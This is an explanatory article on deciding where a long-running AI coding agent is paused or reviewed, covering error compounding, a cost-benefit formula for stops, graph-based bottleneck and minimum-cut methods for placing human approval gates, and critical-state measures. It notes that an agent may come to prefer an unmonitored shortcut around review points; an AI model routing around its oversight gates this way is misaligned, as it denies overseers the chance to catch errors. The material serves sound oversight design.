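# Choosing the points at which a long-running AI agent should be paused or reviewed

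## Background: what stopping an agent partway is for

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing a command, reading the result, and issuing the next command. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, separates the agent proper (the model and its prompting) from the harness, the ordinary software that runs this loop, executes the commands and keeps the records. Agents can now work for a long time without a break. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour run of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. No one will read every command of a run that long as it happens, but a person can look at a few points in it, and the harness can halt the agent at those points and wait.

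The problem is choosing when to pause or review the agent. Engineers and researchers have tried basing that choice on the structure of the task, the model's own uncertainty, or the danger of the next action. They have also tried stopping the agent at set intervals, and having a second model read its work as it proceeds and decide when to stop it.

### One run, step by step

Suppose the maintainer of an open-source library asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how the library reads dates and publish the corrected version to a public package registry, from which other people's software downloads it automatically. The agent opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, sees three failures, edits again, and so on until it publishes. The whole sequence is the trajectory, or run. A step is one action and the observation that follows it, so running the tests and seeing the three failures is one step. Say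 the run has 100 steps and publishing is the last.

In a pause, the agent halts. In a review, a person or a second system inspects its work. In a handoff, a person takes over a decision or the whole task. These often happen together, but they don't have to. A harness can pause an agent that has used up its budget even if no one looks at the work, and a monitoring program can review the log while the agent carries on. A handoff can be as small as the maintainer answering "day first" to a question about date formats. Luo and Leon-Garcia's "human-in-the-loop checkpoint" combines a pause with a request for permission, clarification or other input. "Checkpoint" is more useful in a narrower sense, as a point fixed in advance at which someone will review the work. A trigger is a rule for deciding to stop based on a signal measured during the run.

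### What counts as a state

Several of the methods also need the notion of a state, which causes most of the trouble. A state is a description of the situation sufficient to predict what can happen next. The idea comes from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward). As *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes it, an agent in a state s picks an action a, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of future rewards, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a constant factor. The process is called "Markov" because p(s′ | s, a) depends only on the current state and action, not on how the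 agent reached that state.

That condition holds by construction in a gridworld, the toy problem on which researchers have tried many of these ideas. One example is a ten-by-ten board divided down the middle by a wall with one doorway. The state is the cell the agent occupies. There are at most a hundred states, with four moves each, so anyone can draw the complete state graph, in which the nodes are states and the edges are possible moves. The drawing shows the doorway as a bottleneck state, meaning that every route between the two rooms passes through it.

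The coding agent has nothing like this. It has a growing text history of the request, its own notes, the commands and the output. If the entire history is treated as the state, no state ever occurs twice. Two runs at the same bug will differ in some comment or line of output by the third step, and after that the graph consists of separate paths with no doorway. The history also isn't enough to predict what will happen next, because much of the environment is hidden from the agent. It has not read every file, a colleague may have changed the same module ten minutes ago, and the registry may reject the upload for a reason that appears in no log. This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The harness can make it worse. Chen and colleagues point out that it may summarise or discard earlier material to fit a long task into a short context, at some risk to correctness.

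So anyone who wants to pick stopping points from a state graph has to define the states first. For example, a person or an algorithm must decide that "parser edited, tests failing" is the same state in Tuesday's run as in Wednesday's, even though the two histories have hardly a sentence in common.

### How errors compound

Suppose that each of the 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right, that the steps fail independently, and that a single wrong step ruins the run. The chance of success is then 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 300 steps it is about 5 per cent. To succeed in nine out of ten 500-step runs, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.98 per cent of the time.

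These assumptions are crude and err in both directions. Agents use failing tests to find and repair their own mistakes. If an agent fixes four out of five of its errors, the damaging error rate drops from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the 100-step run succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. But errors are not independent, because a wrong assumption stays in the history and later steps build on it. Chen and colleagues list accumulating error, along with harness failures and gaps in evaluation, among the things that keep agents from finishing long tasks reliably in deployment. Like a failing test, a review partway through gives another chance to repair an error before much else depends on it.

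### How long the tasks are now

The usual measure is the "50 per cent time horizon" from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). It is the time that people typically need for tasks a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. This is human working time, which can be very different from how long the agent runs. In that paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

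METR, the evaluation organisation behind the measure, published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's account of the update, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and such estimates depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent (METR, 2026).

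An agent fails about half the tasks at its 50 per cent horizon. An earlier version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put horizons at 80 per cent success roughly five times shorter. This gives a rough test of the compounding arithmetic. If errors arrived at one constant rate per hour of work on every task, the ratio would be about 3.1 (ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.8). A ratio of five means that success falls off more gently with length, as it would if tasks of equal length differed a lot in risk. Choosing where to stop an agent is worthwhile only if risk is uneven and someone can tell the risky parts from the safe ones beforehand.

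Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents inside OpenAI and Google manage much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) at least shows how often people steer these agents. It used an automated classifier to review OpenAI researchers' sessions with coding agents. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

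It is easy to read too much into that statistic. The hours are estimated human time, an AI system judged the outcomes, and the analysis left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. A successful run that included an intervention might also have succeeded without it. For example, a researcher who types a hint at step 40 may have rescued the task, or may have told the agent something it was about to find out anyway.

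OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 13 per cent in March. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). The rate also varies widely with the kind of work. It is 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

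### What a stop is worth

A stop costs something every time and pays off only sometimes. The trade can be written as

value of a stop = p × c × L − (1 − p) × h − r

where p is the chance that the work contains an error at this point, c the chance that the reviewer catches and fixes it, L the loss that the fix averts, h the average harm of disturbing a run that was going well, and r the reviewer's time. The harm h covers things like a reviewer's wrong suggestion, or an agent that abandons a sound plan because somebody questioned it.

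This example uses invented numbers to estimate how much time a stop saves. The maintainer stops the agent after its first edit. There is a 10 per cent chance of an error, she would catch it 60 per cent of the time, and catching it saves 50 minutes of rework, so the expected saving is 0.1 × 0.6 × 50 = 3 minutes. Disturbing a good run loses half a minute on average, which gives an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 minutes. Reading the edit takes her 2 minutes. On average, the stop therefore saves 3 − 0.45 − 2 = 0.55 minutes. If she catches only 40 per cent of errors, the expected saving from catching them falls to 2 minutes, and the stop loses 0.45 minutes overall.

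The gain is small, and it becomes a loss if the reviewer catches too few errors. With these numbers, she breaks even at a catch rate of 49 per cent. A method for choosing stops can therefore pick exactly the right step and still lose time if the reviewer is tired or has approved the last thirty requests without finding anything wrong. Frequent stopping may well lower c by itself, in which case the stops cannot be valued one at a time.

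In this example, nine out of ten of the maintainer's stops are needless, because the run would have gone well without them. Stopping is still worthwhile if she catches 60 per cent of the problems. So a high rate of needless stops is not enough reason to reject a method without knowing how much is lost to each one and how much the useful stops save.

Setting the value to zero and solving for p gives the chance of error above which a stop pays:

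p* = (h + r) / (c × L + h)

For the edit, with c at 60 per cent, the threshold is about 8 per cent. Suppose publishing a bad release of the package would lead to 600 minutes of apologies, patching and dealing with other people's broken software. With everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 0.7 per cent.

The formula leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for a reviewer. An agent that waits overnight loses eight hours even if the answer takes two minutes to give, and that delay should count against stopping. A review that misses the error counts as useless in the formula, but it may do harm by giving everyone false confidence. L also changes over the run. An early stop can save nearly all of the work that would have followed the error, but it may come before the error occurs.

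### Three questions that are easy to confuse

In the date bug example, the agent reads "03/04/2026" in a data file at step 12 and assumes that the month comes first, but this library puts the day first. The agent rewrites the parser and writes new tests based on that assumption, and at step 41 the tests all pass. From step 45 to step 60 it struggles with time zones, rewriting one expression six times before getting it right. It publishes at step 100.

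This run will fail, and a good predictor might give it poor odds early on, simply because agents often botch date handling. Those odds are an estimate of p for the whole run, so they don't help the maintainer work out where to look.

A stop would help at step 12, where two words from her would settle the matter, or shortly after it. A trigger that responds to visible hesitation would probably call her around step 50 instead. She would inspect the time-zone code, find nothing wrong with it, and let the agent continue. Where a stop would help depends on how c × L changes from one step to the next, and a signal can track the chance of failure quite well while carrying little information about that change.

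In every run, including the good ones, publishing is the action that would do serious harm if it were wrong. It is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable effort or loss. The maintainer can withdraw the release, but not the copies that other people have already installed. A rule that always stops the agent before publishing doesn't require an estimate of how likely the run is to fail. However, the maintainer would then be reviewing a finished change with passing tests, and she may not notice that the date order is wrong.

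Experiments often answer one of these questions but seem to answer another. For example, high accuracy at telling failed runs from successful ones is a result about p. It is relevant to stopping only if the signal arrives early enough for a reviewer to act on it.

### The rules to beat

Four simple rules need no states, no signals and no training, so any cleverer method has to do better than they do.

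Stopping at every step takes the maintainer 200 minutes of reading to protect against a 50-minute loss. Reviewing only at the end takes the least time, but by then the package is out, and the end of a run can look better than it is. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes assignments that appeared complete but had mistakes that took substantial human correction. Stopping at fixed intervals spreads the same few reviews along the run. How far apart they should be depends on the error rate and the effort each check takes. The last rule is to stop at random steps.

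Comparing a method with random stopping shows whether its choice of stops helps, as long as both get the same number of stops. Suppose a review would save a 100-step run only during a particular stretch of 10 consecutive steps, and the maintainer has time for five reviews. Five steps picked at random will hit that window about 42 per cent of the time, and five evenly spaced ones about half the time. A trigger that hits it in 45 per cent of runs is only slightly better than random stopping and worse than even spacing. If only one step in the 100 will do, five random stops find it 5 per cent of the time, so a trigger that finds it 20 per cent of the time is four times as good.

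## Bottleneck states in a known state graph

The doorway in the two-room gridworld is easy to spot on a map. Between 2001 and 2008, reinforcement learning researchers published several algorithms that find it automatically.

The four algorithms below find bottlenecks to help agents learn faster. An untrained agent in the left room, with a goal somewhere in the right one, can wander for hundreds of steps before it happens to go through the doorway. If it has a ready-made routine for reaching the doorway, called an "option", it can use that routine like a single action and spend its time exploring the other room. The algorithms weren't designed for supervision, but they matter for it because they show what someone has to know to find a bottleneck and how reliably the search works.

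### Four ways to find the doorway

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, started from the fact that the doorway turns up in every successful run and is missing from many failed ones. As Klissarov and colleagues write it, the diverse density of a state s is

DD(s) = [product over successful runs of P(s)] × [product over failed runs of (1 − P(s))]

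where P(s) is the share of a run's steps that the agent spends in s. If even one successful run misses a state, its score is zero. That eliminates most of the cells in both rooms, because different runs cross the rooms by different paths.

Some ordinary cells, though, outscore the doorway until enough runs have failed. Suppose two successful runs of 20 steps each cross the doorway once, giving it a score of 1/20 × 1/20 = 0.0025. A busy cell near the start, visited twice in each run, scores 0.01 on the successes alone. If the agent also spends a tenth of each failed run in that cell, every failure multiplies the cell's score by 0.9, so it takes 14 failures that never touch the doorway to bring the cell's score below the doorway's. The method therefore needs many runs, some of them successful. *Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) reports that in a maze with one passage it took about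 25 runs to improve learning significantly.

Their own algorithm looks at the connections between states, so it can find a doorway the agent has seldom used. It turns each visited state into a node and each observed move from i to j into an arc, whose capacity is the share of visits to i that led straight to j. The algorithm then picks a source state in the left room and a target, such as the goal. It looks for the minimum cut, the set of arcs with the smallest total capacity whose removal leaves no route from source to target.

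This can be done by hand on a graph with seven nodes. The rooms are the triangles A-B-C and E-F-G, and the doorway is D, which is connected to C and E. The agent starts at A, its goal is G, and at each node it has moved to every neighbour equally often. C has three neighbours, so the arc from C to D has capacity 1/3. D has two, so the arc from D to E has capacity 1/2. Isolating A would mean removing both of its outgoing arcs, which have a total capacity of 1. The minimum cut is the arc from C to D, and Q-Cut takes D, the state this arc leads to, as the bottleneck.

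A minimum cut can also separate a small, unhelpful group of states from the rest of the map. To prevent this, Q-Cut scores each cut by multiplying the numbers of states on its two sides and dividing by the number of arcs across it, then rejects cuts that score below a threshold. The cut at the doorway scores 3 × 4 / 1 = 12, while a cut around A alone scores 1 × 6 / 2 = 3.

Menache and colleagues ran Q-Cut under the conditions of McGovern and Barto's maze experiment, making a cut every 1,000 steps. Learning improved noticeably within two or three runs, and the agent performed close to optimally within 20 to 30. In a maze with two passages, the algorithm marked both, even when the agent had mostly used one of them. With six rooms, they cut the graph repeatedly and searched each piece separately, finding the first bottleneck on average halfway through the first run.

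Q-Cut has to store every state the agent has visited, and its running time grows with the cube of their number. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, built a graph from only the last 500 moves. Their algorithm, L-Cut, splits this small graph into two blocks X and Y so as to make the following quantity as small as it can:

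NCut = cut(X,Y) / vol(X) + cut(Y,X) / vol(Y)

Here cut(X,Y) is the number of observed moves from X to Y, and vol(X) is the number of observed moves that start anywhere in X. The first fraction therefore estimates the chance that an agent in X leaves it on its next move. If the agent crosses every edge of the seven-node graph once in each direction, the split between A-B-C and the rest gives 1/7 + 1/9, or about 0.25. In the experiments, the value had to be below 0.05. Rooms of three nodes are too easy to leave to meet that threshold, so L-Cut would not accept D as a doorway.

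A short sample can suggest a bottleneck that doesn't exist. For example, an agent that drifts from one side of an open room to the other can leave a record that looks like two rooms with a door between them. L-Cut therefore repeats the test, and accepts a state only if it appears in more than ten samples and lies at the edge of a good cut in more than a quarter of them. In each of 50 repetitions of the two-room experiment, it chose exactly one state, which was the doorway in 34 repetitions and a cell next to the doorway in the other 16.

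Finally, Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, measured how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. The betweenness of a state v is the sum

b(v) = Σ w(s,t) × σ(s,t,v) / σ(s,t)

over all pairs of other states s and t, where σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ(s,t,v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w(s,t) is a weight for the pair. Set all the weights to 1 and count each pair once, ignoring direction. In the seven-node graph, D then lies between each of the three nodes on the left and each of the three on the right, so it scores 9. C lies between A or B and any of the four nodes beyond it, which makes 8, and E also scores 8. The other four nodes score 0.

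In a real gridworld, Şimşek and Barto found that the two cells beside the doorway scored slightly higher than the doorway itself. With n cells in each room, the doorway scores n × n. The cell beside it scores (n − 1) × (n + 1), which is one less, but it also lies on shortest paths between cells in its own room. The path from the cell directly above it to the cell directly below it brings it level with the doorway, and any further path puts it ahead. A triangle has no such paths, so D scores highest there.

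One experiment tested whether these states were useful by giving agents 100 tasks in the two-room world, each with a randomly chosen goal. Agents with routines for reaching the high-scoring states learned much faster than agents without routines. The same number of routines aimed at random states helped far less. However, computing betweenness exactly requires the complete graph. The paper also presents a way to estimate the high-scoring states from many small graphs of 1,000 moves each, but only as a proof of concept.

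### When the graph is large or incomplete

Most of these methods need a list of separate states and a graph of the moves between them. Klissarov and colleagues say that such methods struggle to scale to large, continuous environments. *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* (2024) avoids building the graph by looking for states where the agent's uncertainty about its model of the environment changes. Methods based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how a graph is connected, can approximate the graph's structure with a neural network.

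Adding detail to the state can also hide a doorway that is still there. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) applied local graph partitioning to a map with one bottleneck and varied the number of agents. The method detected the bottleneck easily with one agent, with much less confidence with two, and not at all with three or more. This is probably because each state has to record every agent's position. On a board of 100 cells, "the first agent is in the doorway" is one state when that agent is alone, but up to 10,000 states when there are two others. The same problem is larger for a language-model agent whose state includes the contents of its files.

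A missing edge is more dangerous, because the answer can look clear and still be wrong. Adding an edge between B and F to the seven-node graph lowers the betweenness of D from 9 to 2. B and F now have the highest betweenness, at 4 each, followed by C and E at 2.5 each. No single node separates A from G any longer, because the paths A-B-F-G and A-C-D-E-G share only their endpoints.

If a supervisor draws the graph from recorded runs and none of them used the edge from B to F, D will look like a perfect bottleneck even though the real graph has a way around it. If one run in a hundred takes this shortcut, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 independent recorded runs will all miss it, and a 5 per cent chance that 300 will. These figures assume that the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recordings. The shortcut reaches G in three moves and the route through D takes four, so an agent that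 learns to save steps will come to prefer the shortcut, which nobody is monitoring.

*Methods for Path Set Attribute Calculation in Network Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for communication networks. In its example, removing two links blocks all three listed paths between a pair of nodes, but a fourth, unlisted path still connects them. Blocking every listed path guarantees that the nodes are disconnected only if the list is complete.

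### Should anyone review at a doorway?

There is a reasonable case for reviewing an agent at bottleneck states. If the graph is right, the agent can't finish the task without passing through them. They are also few, so the reviewer has little to read. This matters because people who get too many requests start to click "approve" by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue. And because a reviewer sees the same situation in every run, they can learn what a good run looks like at that point and notice when one differs.

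This analysis covers the routes but not what can go wrong on them. A reviewer at the doorway will see every run that gets that far, but the agent may have nothing to decide there. In a gridworld, it just takes another step to the right. Its position may not reveal an earlier error, and if it broke a vase in the left room, a review at the doorway comes too late to prevent that.

In an experiment by Şimşek and colleagues, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to fetch a passenger from one of four squares and deliver them to another. L-Cut found about 12 subgoals per repetition, and 93 per cent of them were reaching the passenger or picking the passenger up. Those are sensible milestones, but the largest penalty for a single mistake, ten points, is for attempting a pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place, which the taxi can do almost anywhere on the grid. A reviewer who waits at the passenger's square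 will miss most of these mistakes.

In the date-parsing example, "all tests pass" is a bottleneck if the harness blocks publication until that state is reached. But the agent wrote its tests to match its misreading of the date order, so passing them doesn't reveal the error. A reviewer could still catch it by asking how the agent knows which number is the day, but nothing in the graph indicates that this question is needed.

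A rule that stops every run at the doorway does so regardless of what has happened in the run, so the share of needless stops is easy to estimate. It equals the share of runs reaching the doorway that would have gone well without review. Runs that get stuck in the left room never reach the doorway, so they receive no review. In these respects, a bottleneck stop is like a checkpoint set at a fixed place instead of a fixed time.

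People who write about supervising language-model agents mostly decide where to pause or review them by criteria other than an action's position in a state graph. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating attention before consequential or hard-to-reverse changes, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the one who delegated the task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build these systems, describes three common patterns: approval before consequential actions, review of results afterwards, and stopping when there are signs of risk.

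### Cutting the routes to harm

The graph becomes more useful if the supervisor also marks which states are harmful. The problem is then to find the smallest set of states such that every route from the start to a harmful state passes through at least one of them. If the agent halts at every state in that set, and the reviewer turns back each run that would go on to do harm, no run can reach a harmful state. The doorway between the rooms may belong to the set, but not if the vase stands in the left room.

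Menger's theorem, proved by Karl Menger in 1927, gives the size of the set. For any start and target that are not directly connected, the smallest number of intermediate states that separates them equals the largest number of routes between them that share no intermediate state. If that largest number is k, at least k stopping points are needed, because each of those routes needs its own. It is harder to prove that k stopping points are always enough. The theorem also covers several harmful states, since they can be merged into one target.

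Take A as the start and G as the harmful state in the original seven-node graph. All routes go through D, so one review point is enough. With the extra edge from B to F, there are two separate routes, so two review points are needed, such as B and D. To find such a set in a larger graph, one can split each state into an "in" node and an "out" node, join them by an arc of capacity 1, and give every other arc unlimited capacity. The minimum-cut algorithm that Q-Cut uses will then select states instead of edges.

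The smallest set is often not the least disruptive one. In the original graph, C, D and E each separate A from G, so each is a set of size one. If the agent's proper task ends at D, a reviewer at C would interrupt every good run, while a reviewer at E would interrupt only the runs that have already gone too far. The supervisor can account for this by replacing each state's capacity of 1 with the expected disruption from stopping there, including how often good runs visit it. The minimum cut may then contain more states but cause fewer stops. For example, in a hundred good runs, reviewing two states that are each visited three times causes six needless stops, while reviewing one state that every run must pass causes a hundred.

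Using a minimum cut to decide where a person should review an agent's states is an inference from graph theory, but related work comes close. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that the defender in a security game on attack graphs does best by guarding a minimal cut between the attacker's starting points and the target. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies cuts directly to human oversight. Its software reads a developer's workflow graph for an agent, where the nodes are steps such as calling a model, using a tool or asking a person for approval. The software deletes every approval node and searches from the entry. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, the agent could use that tool without human approval, and the developer can fix this before anyone runs the agent.

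The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and all the checks together finish in under a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Xavier and colleagues built 18 test workflows themselves, and 55 per cent of these violated a policy that required a human gate. They warn against reading this figure as a rate for real systems. The check also takes the approval nodes as given, so a developer who wants the smallest sufficient set would have to compute it separately. *Guarded Commits* (2026) includes a check of path coverage just before an irreversible action, and formal supervisors like the one in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) enforce workflow rules while the agent runs.

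Agentproof's guarantee is possible because the developer wrote the graph, so the graph is complete. Some frameworks let the workflow change during a run, and then someone has to check it again. The guarantee covers only the workflow's steps. "Send the reply" is the same node whether the reply is correct or disastrous, so a valid cut ensures that a person can review the reply but not that they will notice a problem.

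Listing the harmful states is difficult for a similar reason. In the date example, the harmful state is "published with the wrong date order". If the graph records only "published, tests passing", good and bad releases are the same node, so the supervisor can't mark only the bad ones. The supervisor has to mark publishing itself as dangerous and stop every release.

When the danger lies in a single recognisable action, a graph may add little. *PACE* (2026), a system that controls what data a language-model agent can pass to its tools, computes a minimum cut through the flow of data behind a proposed tool call. The cut improves on blocking the call only if intervening on the incoming data is possible and less burdensome. *PACE* finds that this is rare for calls the model chooses.

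For a coding agent with free use of a command line, the workflow graph is little more than a loop in which the model proposes a command, the shell runs it, and the model reads the output. Every command, harmful or harmless, passes through the shell, so the smallest cut in the graph is the shell itself, and reviewing there means reviewing every command. To review more selectively, developers would have to divide the agent's work into more informative states or learn from its runs which states matter.

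## Learned subgoals and decisive states

A program can learn from recorded runs which states stand out, even when nobody can draw the full state graph. Some methods select states by how they connect to other states in the agent's experience. Others select states where the choice of action makes a large difference, or where the right action depends on the goal. Developers of language-model agents often skip these methods and let the model list its own milestones.

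### Subgoals at the far ends of the map

The graph Laplacian is a matrix that can be used to give every state a number reflecting its place in the graph. It has each state's number of neighbours on the diagonal, -1 for each pair of neighbouring states, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by a list of numbers, one per state, gives the total difference between each state's number and its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector is a list that this multiplication only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, the eigenvector's numbers change gradually from each state to its neighbours.

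The seven-node graph from earlier has the triangles A-B-C and E-F-G on either side of the doorway D. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0, and the corresponding eigenvector gives every state the same number. The next eigenvalue is about 0.27, and its eigenvector gives A and B the number 1, C 0.73, D 0, E −0.73, and F and G −1. The positive and negative numbers separate the two rooms without anyone having marked them.

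Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned such eigenvectors into goals for an agent. Each move earns a reward equal to the rise in the eigenvector's value, so going from E to D earns 0.73 and going back loses 0.73. An agent that starts at G earns a total of 2 on its way to A and stops there, because no move from A earns a reward. Reversing the eigenvector's signs gives a routine that leads the other way. Machado and colleagues call these routines eigenoptions.

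Both routines pass through the doorway without stopping, because an eigenoption ends where the number is highest. Here that is a far corner, and the doorway's number is halfway between the extremes. The numbers change fastest next to the doorway, so the same eigenvector can help locate a bottleneck. L-Cut uses the Laplacian in this way. The next eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 1.59, gives D the highest number, so its eigenoption leads to the doorway. In a gridworld with four rooms, the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway.

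Machado and colleagues wanted subgoals that help an agent explore. They calculated the average number of random steps an agent needs to get from one state to another. In the four-room world, adding only routines that lead to doorways increased this number, because the agent kept moving between rooms and rarely reached the corners. Adding the first few eigenoptions also increased it, but larger sets reduced it, and agents collected the most reward with 64 eigenoptions.

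The method can work without the graph. A program records how the description of the state changes with each move, then extracts patterns similar to the graph's from those changes. Machado and colleagues tried this on Atari games, describing each state by the 1,024 bits of the console's memory. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, some of the resulting routines led to staircases, ropes and doors. The researchers looked through all 1,024 routines for each game because the usual ranking by eigenvalue may not hold when the record of moves is incomplete.

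The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, gives another way to learn such patterns. For each pair of states s and s′, it holds the number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. If P is the table of move probabilities and γ the discount per step, the full table is

I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. If multiplying by P rescales a pattern by a factor μ, the successor table rescales it by 1/(1 − γμ). For gradual patterns μ is close to 1. With γ at 0.9, a pattern with μ = 0.95 grows about 6.9 times and one with μ = 0.2 only 1.2 times, so the gradual patterns dominate the table. An agent can update these predictions after every move, and a neural network can make them from screen images, so nobody has to store the graph.

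None of this takes into account how much harm a mistake would do. Machado and colleagues deliberately leave reward out so that the same subgoals can serve many tasks. For the date-fixing agent, the states furthest apart in its experience might be the untouched repository and the published release, which the maintainer could have named herself. The experiments measured exploration and reward, so they don't show how often the agent would be stopped needlessly. The predictions also depend on how the agent behaved during the recorded runs, so this method, like a minimum cut, misses any shortcut the agent never took.

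### States where the choice matters

In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. If all the actions in a state have similar values, it hardly matters which one the agent picks. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measure a state's importance as the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average value instead of the worst and call a state critical if the difference exceeds a threshold.

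These invented examples use the chance that a coding run ends well as the value of each action:

| State | Values of the actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent meets "03/04/2026" and can ask, look for clues, or assume the month comes first | 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Nine commands are fine and one deletes the repository | nine at 0.90, one at 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
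| One command works and nine break something | one at 0.90, nine at 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The measures differ most in states where one possible command is ruinous. Amir and Amir warn that subtracting the worst value may make no sense when there are many possible actions, because agents will never consider the worst one. A ruinous command is always possible at a command line, so nearly every step of a coding run would count as important. Subtracting the average has a similar problem, because most of what can be typed at a command line is useless. For a coding agent, either measure would have to compare only the commands the agent is reasonably likely to issue.

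Amir and Amir used their measure to choose clips for people to watch. Their program ran a Pac-Man agent through 50 simulated games and kept 40-step clips around the five most important states. They did this for three agents with different amounts of training, whose average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people then watched clips of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf.

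People's odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with these clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but for all three in a second experiment with 48 people. A version of the program that avoids near-duplicate clips helped people further with the hardest pair. People's confidence in their choices did not reliably match their accuracy.

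This is encouraging because people learned more from five selected moments than from five random ones, and any method for choosing stops has to beat random stopping. But choosing between agents is a different task from catching a mistake during a run. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the selected clips as representative of an agent's best performance, which is not what a reviewer looking for errors needs. *I Don't Think So* (2021) also points out that agents of very different ability can look alike if they act similarly in the most important states.

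Huang and colleagues studied oversight more directly by asking people when they would take control from a program. In the first of two studies, 72 people considered six positions in the video game Pong. They agreed that only two positions, in which the ball was about to reach the paddle, called for a particular move. Some people knew only that the program wins 95 per cent of the time. The rest had seen how it acts in a few critical states, which the researchers had chosen by hand. One set of states was correct, and each of the other sets had one flaw, such as a wrong move or a missing critical state.

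Seeing a wrong move sharply reduced people's trust. A missing critical state did not significantly lower their ratings, although there was weak evidence that it made them take control more often. Almost half of the people who had seen the program play correctly in similar positions would still have taken control needlessly when the ball was about to arrive.

In the second study, 60 people judged two programs that steer a simulated car on a motorway. The programs crashed about equally often, once in 700 steps and once in 640, but the weaker one failed in some simple traffic situations. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of each program, sorted the most critical tenth into ten groups of similar states, and showed people the most critical state from each group. People who had seen these states chose to take control significantly more often from the weaker program. People who had instead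 watched a minute of driving or seen a random selection of states did not. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. All participants responded to traffic situations on a page, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed a problem while the car was moving.

Neither experiment paused an agent. If a harness paused the agent at the most critical tenth of states, a 100-step run would have about ten pauses, however good the agent was. If each pause took two minutes to review, the maintainer would spend about 20 minutes on the run.

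A large value gap means a mistake would be serious, but not that it is likely. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance of choosing wrongly where the gap is 0.7, and a 30 per cent chance where it is 0.2. The expected losses are 0.007 and 0.06, so the review should happen where the gap is smaller.

Huang and colleagues also give a version of their measure that needs no value estimates. It marks a state as critical when the policy strongly prefers a few actions, so it would stop the agent where it is most certain, the opposite of a trigger based on uncertainty. This version depends on an unusual kind of training that rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while still doing well, so that it acts decisively only where the choice matters. An agent that learns from reward alone may act decisively everywhere, which makes every state look critical.

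A worse problem with relying on the agent's own value estimates is that the error that makes a review worthwhile can also hide where the review should happen. At step 12 of the date-fixing run, the true chance of success after assuming that the month comes first is 0.20. The agent makes that assumption because it thinks the chance is much higher, say 0.88. On its own estimates, the gap between best and worst is then only 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the state looks unimportant.

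Amir and Amir recognise that a weak agent may miss states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining estimates from several agents. That helps only if the agents don't share the same mistake. A language model normally provides probabilities for the next word rather than estimates of future reward, so someone would have to train a value function before using either measure on a coding agent. One can also measure step values by re-running the agent, but this takes more computation.

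### Where the goal changes the action

Much of what an agent does would be the same whatever its exact goal. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) looks for the states where the agent's action does depend on its goal, which it calls decision states. In its example, an agent starts at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, and the goal is at one end of the top. The agent should go up the corridor whichever end that is, and has to consult its goal only when it reaches the junction.

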